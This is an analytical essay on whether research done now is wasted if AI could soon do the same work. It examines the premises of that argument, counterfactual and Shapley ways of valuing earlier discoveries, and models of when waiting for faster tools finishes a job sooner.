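# Is Research Wasted If Future AI Could Soon Do the Same Work?

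## The argument that coming AI makes present research redundant

The redundancy argument is that research done now is wasted because an AI system will soon be able to reproduce it. People make this argument about mathematics, medicine, economics and AI research itself, and usually give a date by which they expect AI to be able to do the work. They conclude that researchers should wait or do something else.

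Phillip Isola's *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) lists ten questions that worry students starting a PhD in AI, with a short reply to each. One worry is that an AI will do better next year whatever the student does this year. Isola replies that getting from this year to next year might require the student's work. Another worry comes from someone who designs algorithms for cancer diagnosis and has heard that AI will cure cancer in N years. Isola replies that N years is a lot of lives, and that N years could turn into 10N. Isola also says that people will want human experts even when machines are smarter, and that a PhD student can change course as the frontier moves. These replies do not all answer the same claim. In the cancer example, the first reply accepts the predicted date and counts the deaths before it, while the second doubts the date.

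Other versions of the argument are blunter. David Bessis's *Letter to a PhD student* answers someone who asked whether good current research is "all for naught" if artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do all intellectual labor, is one to three years away. In September 2026 the mathematician Ken Ono told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might graduate into a profession that "might not even exist", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

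Ono had grounds for the warning. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) observe in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's Claude models. Experimental science is further behind. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* describes AI agents that draw new conclusions from open brain data in minutes, but predicts that experiments on animal behavior will need people to carry them out for many years.

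Research is more exposed to this worry than some other pursuits. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that professional Go players still compete with each other although machines beat them all, whereas a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it. If a result needs to be found only once, it matters who would otherwise have found it and when.

### The six premises

Written out, the argument needs six premises:

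1. AI will be able to do the task within one to three years.
2. Someone will then set it to do the task.
3. Its ability to do the task does not depend on the present work.
4. Its result will replace everything that the present work gives.
5. People lose little in the interval.
6. The effort has a better use now.

Someone who says "AI could do it later" has asserted only the first of these. Mark Braverman (2026) tells fellow mathematicians that "a forecast is not a plan" in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

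Premises 1 to 5 describe what would happen if the researcher did not do the work. A counterfactual comparison sets that against what happens if the researcher does it. Suppose Isola's student of cancer diagnosis would have an algorithm ready in one year. If nobody else would produce one as good before an AI did so in two years, the student's work gives patients one extra year of better diagnosis. If another laboratory would produce one in eighteen months, the work gives patients six extra months, and the date of the AI does not affect the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise values discoveries in general by how much sooner the world has them.

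#### Whether AI will be able to do it in time

A capability forecast estimates when AI will be able to do a given task. It should give a range of dates with a probability for each, because the range affects the estimate of how much time present research saves. Suppose, using invented numbers, the student thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI will match the algorithm in six months, a 50% chance that it will take two years, and a 25% chance that it will take ten. The student's year of work would then bring the result forward by nothing, one year, or nine years, respectively. The average is 2.75 years, while the most likely date alone gives only one. Isola's remark about 10N refers to this long tail.

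AI can also achieve results sooner than people expect. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner on 19 November at which someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

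A forecast also has to be about the specific task. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The result is impressive, but it left about nine in ten of the problems unsolved. A mathematician working on one of those has good reason to expect AI to solve it sooner than previously forecast, but no reason to treat it as already solved.

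Some people would grant this premise for nearly everything. Marginal Revolution's *Advice for economics graduate students (and faculty?) vis-a-vis AI* (2026) treats it as the most likely case that models will be better than people at all intellectual tasks, including taste, and advises looking for work that requires physical presence, such as gathering data in the field or persuading a politician. But a claim about what models will be able to do does not settle whether anyone will use them for the student's problem, or what patients lose before then.

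#### Whether anyone will ask it to

Being able to do a piece of research doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. The neuroscience archive DANDI holds more than 1,000 datasets that anyone can analyze for free, but The Transmitter notes that scientists have made relatively little use of such resources because each new dataset takes a lot of effort to understand. AI agents may well remove that particular obstacle.

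Price is a weaker obstacle than it looked in September. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent at least about $15 million that month on computing for a single proof. A month later, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that each of the 372 results cost $100 to $1,000. We can therefore safely assume that somebody will try to solve a well-known open problem with AI. This is less certain for a narrow question that interests few people, because someone must still think to ask it and then check the answer.

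#### Whether the AI would manage without the present work

Years ago, in the physics forum thread *If AI could replace physicists why should we still research?*, a user called Gjmdp asked why anyone should keep doing research if a machine would one day do a century of physics in a second. One reply was that nobody knew when or if this would happen, and that without the research it never would. Isola makes the same point about getting from this year to next year.

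This is hard to dispute as a point about research in general, but it is a much weaker defense of any one project, since an AI might do just as well without that project. Occasionally the dependence is visible. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose responses appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favorite trick of his own, along with two recent papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Those solutions evidently drew on Sauer's work, but nobody can say whether the model would have found another route without it.

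#### Whether the result is all that the work gives

The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes an AI producing in ten minutes what a doctoral student produces in a three-month rotation, a trial period in a laboratory. The author is impressed, but points out that a rotation is meant to give the student enough understanding and interest to work on a problem for several years, not to produce output. Etingof and Gerovitch make a similar case for mathematics. They argue that it not only yields truths and tools but is also part of human culture and trains people to think, and that machine-made theorems alone don't serve these last two purposes.

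Radiology is the usual example of a failed prediction that AI would replace experts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected software to read scans better than they could within five years. Bessis points out that the United States now has a shortage of radiologists, and takes this as a sign that the job always involved more than spotting tumors.

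How much this premise matters depends on who wants the work. It holds where the result is the only thing anyone wants. A patient waiting for a diagnosis, for example, wants the right answer and has no stake in who understood what along the way.

#### What people lose in the interval

Leaving research to future AI can harm people by delaying results they need. Isola's cancer case is the clearest example. If the diagnostic algorithm works, people die each year it is delayed, and a better algorithm later would not save them. The premise that waiting does little harm is far easier to accept in pure mathematics. Braverman, who defends human mathematics at length, concedes that most theorems have no direct practical application. For many of them, a three-year delay harms nobody except perhaps the people who wanted to prove them.

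#### Whether the effort has a better use

The opportunity cost of a piece of work is the value of the best alternative use of the same effort. Without a premise about opportunity cost, the argument gives nobody a reason to stop doing research. A year spent on something an AI will soon redo is no loss if the researcher would otherwise have done little of value. Isola's last reply is that one may do a PhD simply "for the love of the game", which means the work can also have value for the person doing it.

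In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, warned young scientists against working extremely hard for two years on a project that AI would let them do in three days if they started two years later. On those figures, waiting delays the result by only three days and frees two years, so the value of waiting depends on what the researcher does with that time. Sohl-Dickstein advised using it for other research, on targeted projects done in fairly large collaborations that can finish quickly, with methods that improve as AI does.

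The other use must also be less exposed to AI than the project it displaces, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews tells doctoral students that they are in the middle of an investment with a high opportunity cost, and asks them to plan for several possible futures. Andrews reasons that if models did every intellectual task better than people, every skill a student could acquire now would pay badly, so considering that future gives little help in choosing between skills. It might be a reason to leave and earn as much as possible now, a response Andrews mentions without endorsing.

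People also reach the same practical conclusion for a reason other than redundancy. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues against working directly on post-alignment problems, which are those that would remain even if developers could make AI systems act as intended. It does so on the grounds that these problems are too hard to solve within a decade, and transformative AI might arrive by then. On this argument, the research fails before transformative AI arrives, rather than being made redundant by AI that later does the same work. Evidence that AI is improving quickly supports both arguments, which makes them easy to confuse.

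The argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all six together a chance of about 26%. This figure is rough, because several of the premises can be partly true. For example, an AI result may replace most of what the work gives, or people may lose a little in the interval. But 80% is generous for some of the premises, and in the cancer case the one about the interval is probably simply false.

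### Three meanings of "wasted"

The argument is appealing partly because the word "wasted" conflates three claims: that something later overtook the work, that the work made no difference, and that the decision to do it was a mistake.

We can show that AI has overtaken a piece of work without a theory of value, by pointing to a later result that does the same thing as well or better. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for many years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in October.

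To claim that research made no difference, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and people often skip that comparison. Sohl-Dickstein recalls that researchers at top universities spent whole careers designing by hand the features that image-recognition programs looked for, until larger models trained on more data made all of it irrelevant to the present. This shows that the larger models overtook the work. To prove that the work made no difference, one would also have to show that nobody benefited from the older programs in the meantime and that nothing later developed from them.

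Whether a decision was a mistake depends on what the person could have known at the time and what else they could have done. Suppose the AI in the cancer example arrives after six months, and the student's half-finished algorithm helps no patient. Starting the algorithm still had an expected gain of 2.75 years, so it was a good decision unless the student had something better to do with the year.

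Work that AI overtakes can still have been well worth doing. In September 2026 some 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered an approach to such questions in recent years, and the proof went further than they had. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster give substantially different accounts of the part Buckmaster and Alpöge played, but Aaronson notes that both accounts agree that everything built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Europa Press' *Claves del programa matemático español en la respuesta de la IA* (2026) identifies this approach as the pair's "layer cascade" strategy. AI overtook Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa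 by using their work, so being overtaken is a poor reason to think they were mistaken to do it.

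## What a discovery is worth if it would have come later anyway

The premise that people lose little in the interval depends on how much it matters to get a result sooner. In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that think far better than people, Nick Bostrom proposed that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. This may be much less than the value of the information itself. For example, if a mathematician settles a famous question one month before somebody else would have, the benefit is having the answer a month earlier.

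Bostrom opens the chapter with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, shows that the winner "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) and urges angry colleagues to keep reading, because Bostrom does not call the medalists' theorems unimportant. Bostrom asks whether it mattered that a theorem came out sooner, and what such a good mathematician could have done with the time instead. An earlier date matters most when people use the result at once. If they only build more theory on it, the date matters only if that theory is important and urgent.

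Bostrom expected that machines, or people with enhanced minds, would one day answer the deepest questions of science and philosophy better than anyone now alive. He therefore proposes postponing some of these "eternal questions" and using the time to make it more likely that humanity will have competent successors. In a footnote, he says he doesn't want everyone to abandon pure mathematics, and suggests only that "at the margin" some of the best minds might move to problems where an earlier answer makes a difference. Telling a whole profession to stop goes far beyond this proposal.

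It is also hard to say which questions can wait. In *Superintelligence 29*, the last session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that the hardest problems Bostrom raises are about what "value" means, and that philosophy is the field furthest behind. Bostrom does say that some philosophical problems bear on humanity's survival. So whether a question can wait depends on when somebody will need the answer, not on its subject.

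### The years gained

Bostrom gives no formula, but the idea is easy to write as one. Let T₁ be the year in which people can start using the result if the researcher does the work, and T₀ the year in which they could start using it otherwise. The value V of doing the work is then

V = Σ b(t) / (1 + r)^t + F

where the sum runs over the years after T₁, up to and including T₀. Here b(t) is the benefit people get from the result in year t, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. F is the value of any later work that the result brings forward. The years gained are T₀ − T₁.

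Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. A research team can have it ready in one year, and an AI would have it ready in three. Because of the team, patients get the treatment in years two and three, which saves 2,000 lives. After that the treatment would exist either way, so the team's work adds nothing more.

The dates in this example are when patients get the treatment, but forecasts about AI often predict when it will make the discovery. If the AI found its treatment in year three but doctors then needed two years of trials, T₀ would be year five and the team's work would save 4,000 lives.

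Discounting changes little over such short periods. At 3% a year, the 2,000 lives count as about 1,860. Many people would refuse to discount lives at all. A contributor to *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* says that a rate of zero is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The contributor adds that many of its members would set the rate slightly higher because nobody knows how long humanity will last.

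Suppose nobody will use a theorem for ten years, and an AI would prove it in three. If a mathematician proves it this year, b(t) is zero in each of the three years gained, and F is zero because no other work was held up without it. On this measure, the proof is worth nothing. If the AI would have needed fifteen years, the same proof would be worth five years of use, from year ten to year fifteen.

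A discovery can come decades early and still make little difference. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored it until others arrived at the same laws in 1900. A contributor to the online discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* concludes that Mendel got credit for being first but didn't have much effect on what happened later.

Still, the theorem is worth more than zero if anyone simply wants to know whether it is true. Their pleasure in knowing belongs in b(t), and a mathematician who dies in year two would never have found out without the earlier proof. Häggström also considers and rejects the idea that the value lies mainly in the process of discovery.

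The formula leaves out the effect on whoever would have done the work later. The notes to *Superintelligence 29* point out that solving a mathematical problem now also frees someone in the future to do something else. This is a real gain if that person would have spent five years on the problem, but a much smaller one if an AI would have solved it using few resources.

### How late the result would otherwise have been

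Nobody can observe when a discovery would have been made without the person who made it. The blog post *Leading The Parade* suggests two kinds of evidence: whether others found the same thing at about the same time, and how long the necessary ingredients had been available. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world would have had it at about the same time with only one of them. But according to the post, the core ideas of Claude Shannon's theory of information would probably have taken decades longer without him. The main earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about twenty years old, and nobody had got far with it in the meantime.

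The author believes that most famous discoveries were more like calculus, and wonders whether ten years is close to the most anyone has gained. Nobody seems to have checked this systematically. If it is roughly right, it weakens the redundancy argument, because a project that beats AI by two or three years would compare well with much of the research that made people famous.

Hong Wang's Fields Medal is a recent test of Bostrom's joke. Wang was one of the four medalists in July 2026 (Howlett, *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*, 2026). Early in 2025, Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which holds that any set containing a unit line segment in every direction has the same dimension as the space that contains it. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved a stronger statement that implies the conjecture in every dimension.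 *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, remarks that a celebrated human breakthrough had become a special case of an AI result in only a year and a half.

Wang and Zahl gained exactly a year and a half only if the AI would have proved the three-dimensional case on the same day without them, which is doubtful. Earlier that month OpenAI had released manuscripts that included a proof of the four-dimensional case, and 虎嗅's *王虹靠三维挂谷拿菲尔兹奖，OpenAI用3小时就解决了四维版？* (2026) notes that they explicitly built on Wang's work. If the model needed that work, Wang and Zahl gained more than a year and a half. The theorem has no obvious practical use, so most of its value on Bostrom's measure must come from F, the mathematics that it brought forward.

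AI results can be redundant too. In August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems, including whether there are "nonsofic" groups, which are infinite groups that finite structures cannot approximate. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two already available models, Sol and Fable, then proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions. This suggests that someone could have had the proof earlier just by asking, and that Astra may have brought it forward by only a short time. The evidence is imperfect because it is easier to look for a proof when you know one exists.

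### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström found a puzzle in Bostrom's account. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a formula for the average cost of the cheapest way to pair up two equal groups when each pair's cost is random. Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof the same day.

To sharpen the puzzle, Häggström makes one assumption he calls almost true (the teams worked independently), one he calls plainly false (two proofs are no better than one) and one he calls pure speculation (without either team, the proof would have taken another ten years).

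If Linusson and Wästlund had done something else, the world would still have had the proof that day from the other paper. The same is true in reverse, so on Bostrom's measure both papers are worth nothing. Yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years.

Things are often worth more together than separately. Häggström's example is a hot dog and a bun, neither of which is much of a meal alone. But each of these papers already contains the whole proof, which is why the result seems so strange.

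The numbers are consistent, because zero is the loss if one team stops and ten years is the loss if both do. Trouble starts when someone uses either number to decide how much credit each team deserves. There are several ways to divide the ten years, and they suit different purposes:

| Way of counting | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each team's counterfactual effect | 0 years each | What would we lose if only this team had done something else? |
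| Joint effect | 10 years for the pair | What would we lose if neither team had done the work? |
| Priority | All 10 years to the first team, or a tie | Who should get the prize? |
| Expected effect, judged beforehand | 10 years × the chance that the other team fails | Should this team start? |
| Shapley value | 5 years each | How can we share out the total evenhandedly? |

To decide whether to pursue a result, a team needs an estimate of its value made beforehand. If Linusson and Wästlund had thought the other team had a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected value of their own success would have been getting the result five years sooner.

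The Shapley value also gives five years. It is calculated by supposing that the teams join the project one at a time and crediting each with what it adds when it joins. A team adds ten years if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average over both orders is five. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends this method over counterfactual impact and uses it to give Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for calculus. Shapley shares always add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing.

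The answer depends on who counts as a contributor, as Sempere acknowledges. Suppose we divide the credit among the five mathematicians instead of the two teams, and assume that each proof needed every member of its team. Linusson and Wästlund then get three years each, while Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma get one year and four months each. The smaller team's total rises from five years to six.

Sempere also argues that people should use Shapley values to decide what to do. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund one project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each would have a counterfactual impact of 15 by funding it. If they choose it because 15 is more than 10, they produce 15 units in total when they could have produced 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for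 the separate ones, so comparing Shapley values would lead them to fund the separate projects.

This works while both of them can still change their plans. If Bob has already committed to the joint project, Alice should join it, because otherwise the total would fall from 15 to 10.

A researcher who expects AI to solve a problem regardless is in Alice's position after Bob has committed. Suppose a mathematician can prove a theorem in year one, an AI will prove it in year three, and without either it would take until year thirteen. The Shapley value credits the mathematician with seven of the twelve years saved and the AI with five. That may be a reasonable way to share the honor, but a mathematician deciding whether to do the work should count only two years, because the AI will prove the theorem in year three anyway.

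Häggström's assumption that the teams worked independently may not hold. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the effort that solved the Navier–Stokes problem began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumors that two other Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI also followed a direction it had learned about from his work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. A group that leads another to start sooner or choose a better route has brought the result forward, even if it finishes second.

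### Not knowing when anyone will need a result

A commenter on Häggström's post, whom Häggström calls Bo, objected that Bostrom's test is of little use because nobody can tell when a result will be needed. Bo's main example was the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of numbers that is just over a century old and that Google's original method for ranking web pages relied on. Bo wrote that Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but that a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Fermat's little theorem, a fact about prime numbers, dates from 1640, and cryptographers first used it to protect messages more than three centuries later. Bo asked who could have worked out in advance which of these results could wait.

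Häggström agreed that the problem is terribly complex, but replied that people have to set research priorities under uncertainty, as they make every other decision. Mathematicians already do, since they would rather prove the Riemann hypothesis than find out whether an arbitrary interval contains an even or odd number of primes. If they had no idea which questions mattered more, they couldn't choose what to work on. Bo granted that the urgency is clear for an Ebola treatment or a new antibiotic, but still maintained that it usually isn't.

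Bo is right that nobody could have foreseen web search in 1912. But when AI is expected to produce a result within about three years, the researcher only has to judge whether anyone will need it before then, which is much easier than predicting all its future uses. On this question, Bo's examples support Bostrom, since delaying either theorem by three years would have made no difference to Google or cryptography.

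But they don't show that such a delay would have been harmless. Bo argued more broadly that a theorem is useful as part of a web of other results. Mathematicians may have built on both theorems long before any engineer did, and a delay could have held up some of that work. This loss belongs in F and is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A researcher can at least ask whether colleagues are waiting for the result now.

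Bo also argued that the real discovery in both cases was an interesting new question, such as how to rank web pages, rather than the solution to a problem already posed. This matters for the redundancy argument because a researcher who thinks of a question nobody else would ask for twenty years may bring the discovery forward by almost that long, even if an AI could answer the question tomorrow.

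### Whether getting there sooner has lasting value

The formula stops counting direct benefits at T₀, when the world would have had the result anyway. But if every kind of progress came a year sooner, the world might stay a year ahead permanently. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines what that would be worth.

Ord imagines a graph of people's quality of life over time, which generally rises. If all progress came a year earlier, each year would have the quality that the next year would otherwise have had. Over the whole of history, humanity would skip one year at today's quality and, if its end comes on a fixed date, get one extra year at the final quality. Although life would be better in almost every later year, the total gain would be only the difference between those two years. That could be large if life at the end is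 much better than it is now.

Humanity's end may not come on a fixed date, though. An asteroid would arrive at the same time however fast science advanced, but if humanity destroys itself with a technology it invents, advancing progress by a year also brings the disaster a year closer. Humanity then loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

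If the final years would be ten times as good as the present one, faster progress is worth having on average as long as there is more than a 10% chance that it doesn't change when the end comes. Economists often avoid the problem of an earlier end by discounting future benefits. Ord objects that this justifies faster progress only by being impatient, because it gives less weight to the people who would lose out at the end.

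Ord's essay is about all progress moving forward together, and it doesn't argue that progress is bad. A single research project has a much smaller effect. Forethought notes that even a whole field that gets ahead may have to wait for the others, so one theorem is unlikely to advance civilization by a year. In most cases its lead over AI will disappear when the AI catches up. The benefits can still be permanent for the people who received them, such as the 2,000 patients who survived because they got the treatment in years two and three, before an AI produced it.

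Whether it is good to make a discovery sooner also depends on the project. A cancer treatment is very unlikely to hasten the end of humanity, so bringing it forward by two years is good. Work that makes a catastrophic weapon easier to build is worse the sooner it arrives, so the years gained are a reason not to do it. Ord therefore suggests that changing which kinds of progress come first may be better than speeding up all of them.

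## When waiting for better tools finishes the job sooner

In Sohl-Dickstein's example, a scientist who starts two years late finishes just three days after one who starts now. On a long job, the late starter can finish first if tools improve quickly enough.

### Buying the computer later

In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when delaying a long computation would finish it sooner. Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. In their model, a researcher buys one computer and runs the whole job on it.

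Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today. A researcher who waits s months can buy one that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and finishes the job after

T(s) = s + N / 2^(s/18)

months, counting from today. Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the wait with the earliest finish:

s* = (18 / ln 2) × ln(N / (18 / ln 2)) ≈ 26 ln(N / 26)

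Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, is the time computers take to become e (about 2.72) times as fast. If N is less than 26, the formula gives a negative wait, so the researcher should start at once.

The threshold is 26 months because each month of delay shortens the run by about one twenty-sixth. Waiting a month therefore saves more than two months on a 60-month job, but only one month on a 26-month job, which just makes up for the delay. The researcher should keep waiting until the job would take 26 months on a new computer, however long it would take today.

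Gottbrath and colleagues describe a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer. After a year, a new computer is 1.59 times as fast and does the job in 26 months. A researcher who waits for it finishes after about 38 months in all, 3.25 months sooner than by starting at once. The gain is much larger for longer jobs. A ten-year job finishes soonest if the researcher waits about 40 months to start it, and it then takes five and a half years in total, including the wait.

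But waiting can take longer even when later tools are much faster. A reader of the space blog Centauri Dreams ran a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine, and estimated about 25 years later that a $400 home computer could do it in under two hours. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, waiting finishes a job sooner only if the job would otherwise take more than 26 months, so starting in 1982 was still the quickest way to get the answer.

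### A race between two groups

The chemist Daan Frenkel describes the same problem as a race in *Simulations* (2012). One group starts a calculation on the best computer available, while a second group waits for a faster one. The threshold is again 26 months, which Frenkel writes as 2.17 years. If the calculation would take the first group five years, the second group can wait 1.8 years and finish four years after the first group started. It would still finish first with any wait of up to about 4.3 years. Frenkel concludes that it isn't useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years.

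In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle meant to take 35 years. Solvers had to square a number about 80 trillion times, dividing by a fixed number each time and keeping the remainder. Each squaring needed the result of the one before, so splitting the work among many computers would not help. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computation. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after only two months.

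Fabrot won by 25 days. If Cryptophage had started a month earlier, it would have won despite giving Fabrot a head start of about three years. Waiting for better computers was only part of the reason Cryptophage was so fast. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Fabrot used an ordinary PC processor, while Cryptophage used a programmable chip and a new squaring algorithm designed by one of its members.

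### The best date to leave for another star

Even if tools keep improving forever, waiting a little longer is not always worthwhile. Andrew Kennedy (2006) showed this in *Interstellar Travel*, using the example of a journey to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. He uses the term "incentive trap" for the problem that people may put off a voyage for as long as they expect a faster ship to overtake them. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years and finds that people who left later have already settled the destination.

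The trip to Barnard's Star would take about 12,000 years at 150 kilometers per second. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's calculation that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the shortest total time is about 780 years, made up of a 635-year wait and a 145-year trip. These figures fit a ship speed that doubles every century, which is growth of 0.7% a year, so the 1.4% is probably not the growth rate of speed. The astronomer René Heller reads it as growth in speed and reports Kennedy's shortest total time as 712 years.

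*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) estimated a faster rate of growth in travel speed from historical data. The first steam locomotive moved at about one meter per second in 1804, and the Voyager 1 probe was leaving the solar system at about 17,000 meters per second in 2015. Speed therefore grew by an average of 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, travelers on a trip that would take 100 years today would arrive soonest if they waited 33 years to leave, reaching their destination 55 years from now. Waiting doesn't help for a star that we could already reach in less than about 22 years.

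The best departure date exists because each year of waiting shortens the trip by a fixed percentage, which saves less time as the trip gets shorter. At Heller's rate of about 4.5%, waiting a year saves four and a half years when the trip takes 100 years, but only one year when it takes 22. After that, waiting longer delays arrival. A crew that leaves on the best date will arrive before every crew that leaves earlier or later, even if ships keep getting faster forever.

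Kennedy calls it irrational to hold back from a journey for fear that future technology will make it redundant, partly because leaving earlier may turn out to be better if the growth rate changes. The best date is sensitive to that rate. Heller's rate moves the best departure for Kennedy's 12,000-year trip from about 635 years away to about 137, ignoring the effects of relativity.

### Work that can take up better tools midway

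These calculations for computers and starships assume that people keep the tools they start with. A starship's crew cannot install an engine invented after they leave, but Frenkel admits that the assumption is "somewhat unrealistic" for computers. In most research, people can switch to better tools midway. A reader makes this point about AI projects in a comment on One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. When a new model comes out, a team can switch to it and keep its data, its tests and what it has learned about the problem.

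Suppose a researcher always uses the best tools available. Set today's speed at 1 and let it grow continuously at rate g, so that it is e^(gt) after t months. By month T, someone who started at once has done

(e^(gT) − 1) / g

months of work, measured at today's speed. The job is finished when this equals N, which happens at

T = ln(1 + gN) / g

Someone who waits s months misses the work done in that time and finishes at

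T = ln(e^(gs) + gN) / g

Since e^(gs) is greater than 1 for any wait, the second date is always later. Once the late starter begins, both researchers work at the same speed, but the early starter has already done part of the job.

The table gives finishing times in months when speed doubles every 18 months.

| Length of job at today's speed | Start now, keep the same tools | Best wait, then keep the same tools | Start now, upgrade throughout |
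|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 24 (no wait) | 17.0 |
| 41.2 | 41.2 | 38.0 (wait 12.0) | 24.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 47.7 (wait 21.7) | 31.1 |
| 120 | 120 | 65.7 (wait 39.7) | 44.8 |

In the 41.2-month case, a researcher who starts immediately and keeps upgrading finishes after 24.7 months. One who waits a year and then does the same finishes after 30.0 months, including the wait. The twelve months of early work therefore bring the result forward by 5.3 months.

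Starting early is worthwhile if getting the result sooner matters more than what the researcher could otherwise do with the extra time. The early starter works for 24.7 months and the late starter for 18.0, so getting the result 5.3 months sooner takes an extra 6.7 months of work. If the result is a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, having it that much sooner saves about 440 people. If it is a theorem that nobody is waiting for, the researcher could probably do something more useful with the time.

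Upgrading tools partway through a project also changes Sohl-Dickstein's example. In it, a two-year project would take three days if started two years later, which requires research to become about 16 times as fast each year. If research speeds up smoothly and the scientist keeps switching to the latest tools, a project started now takes only about eight months. A scientist who waits two years then finishes about sixteen months behind, rather than three days. Waiting only six months causes much less delay. That scientist finishes about ten months from now, so working through those six months brings the result forward by only about seven weeks.

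Early work on Rivest's puzzle would have saved even less time. The Register (2019) reports that Rivest's 35-year estimate assumed solvers would switch to a new machine every year. In a talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest put the speed of a 1999 computer at 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. At that speed, the whole puzzle would have taken about 850 years. Fabrot's machine averaged about 780,000 squarings a second. If someone had run the 1999 computer for the whole first year and Fabrot had continued from the result, Fabrot would have saved a day and a half. Cryptophage would have saved less than two hours.

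#### Projects that are only partly upgradable

Some parts of a project may be upgradable while others are not. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) studies how long a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, should last if it has to finish by a deadline. If developers keep the same chips and algorithms throughout, the best length is 1/g, the same threshold as in the computer example.

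With the growth rates they used for hardware, algorithms and budgets, this comes to about 6.5 months. If developers can add better chips during the run but have to keep the algorithms they started with, it rises to 10.2 months. A mathematician can be in a similar position if they can switch to a better model at any time but have to keep the approach they chose at the start.

Sevilla and colleagues also found that being able to swap hardware makes no difference when the budget is fixed. Developers should then spend all of it when it buys the most computing before the deadline. Money spent on today's computers is not available for next year's, so saving it can make sense even when the work itself is upgradable. Labor can't be saved in this way, because a researcher who does nothing this year will not have twice as many working hours next year.

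The models of Gottbrath and Frenkel count only the finishing date, so they leave out whatever a person produces on other projects while waiting.

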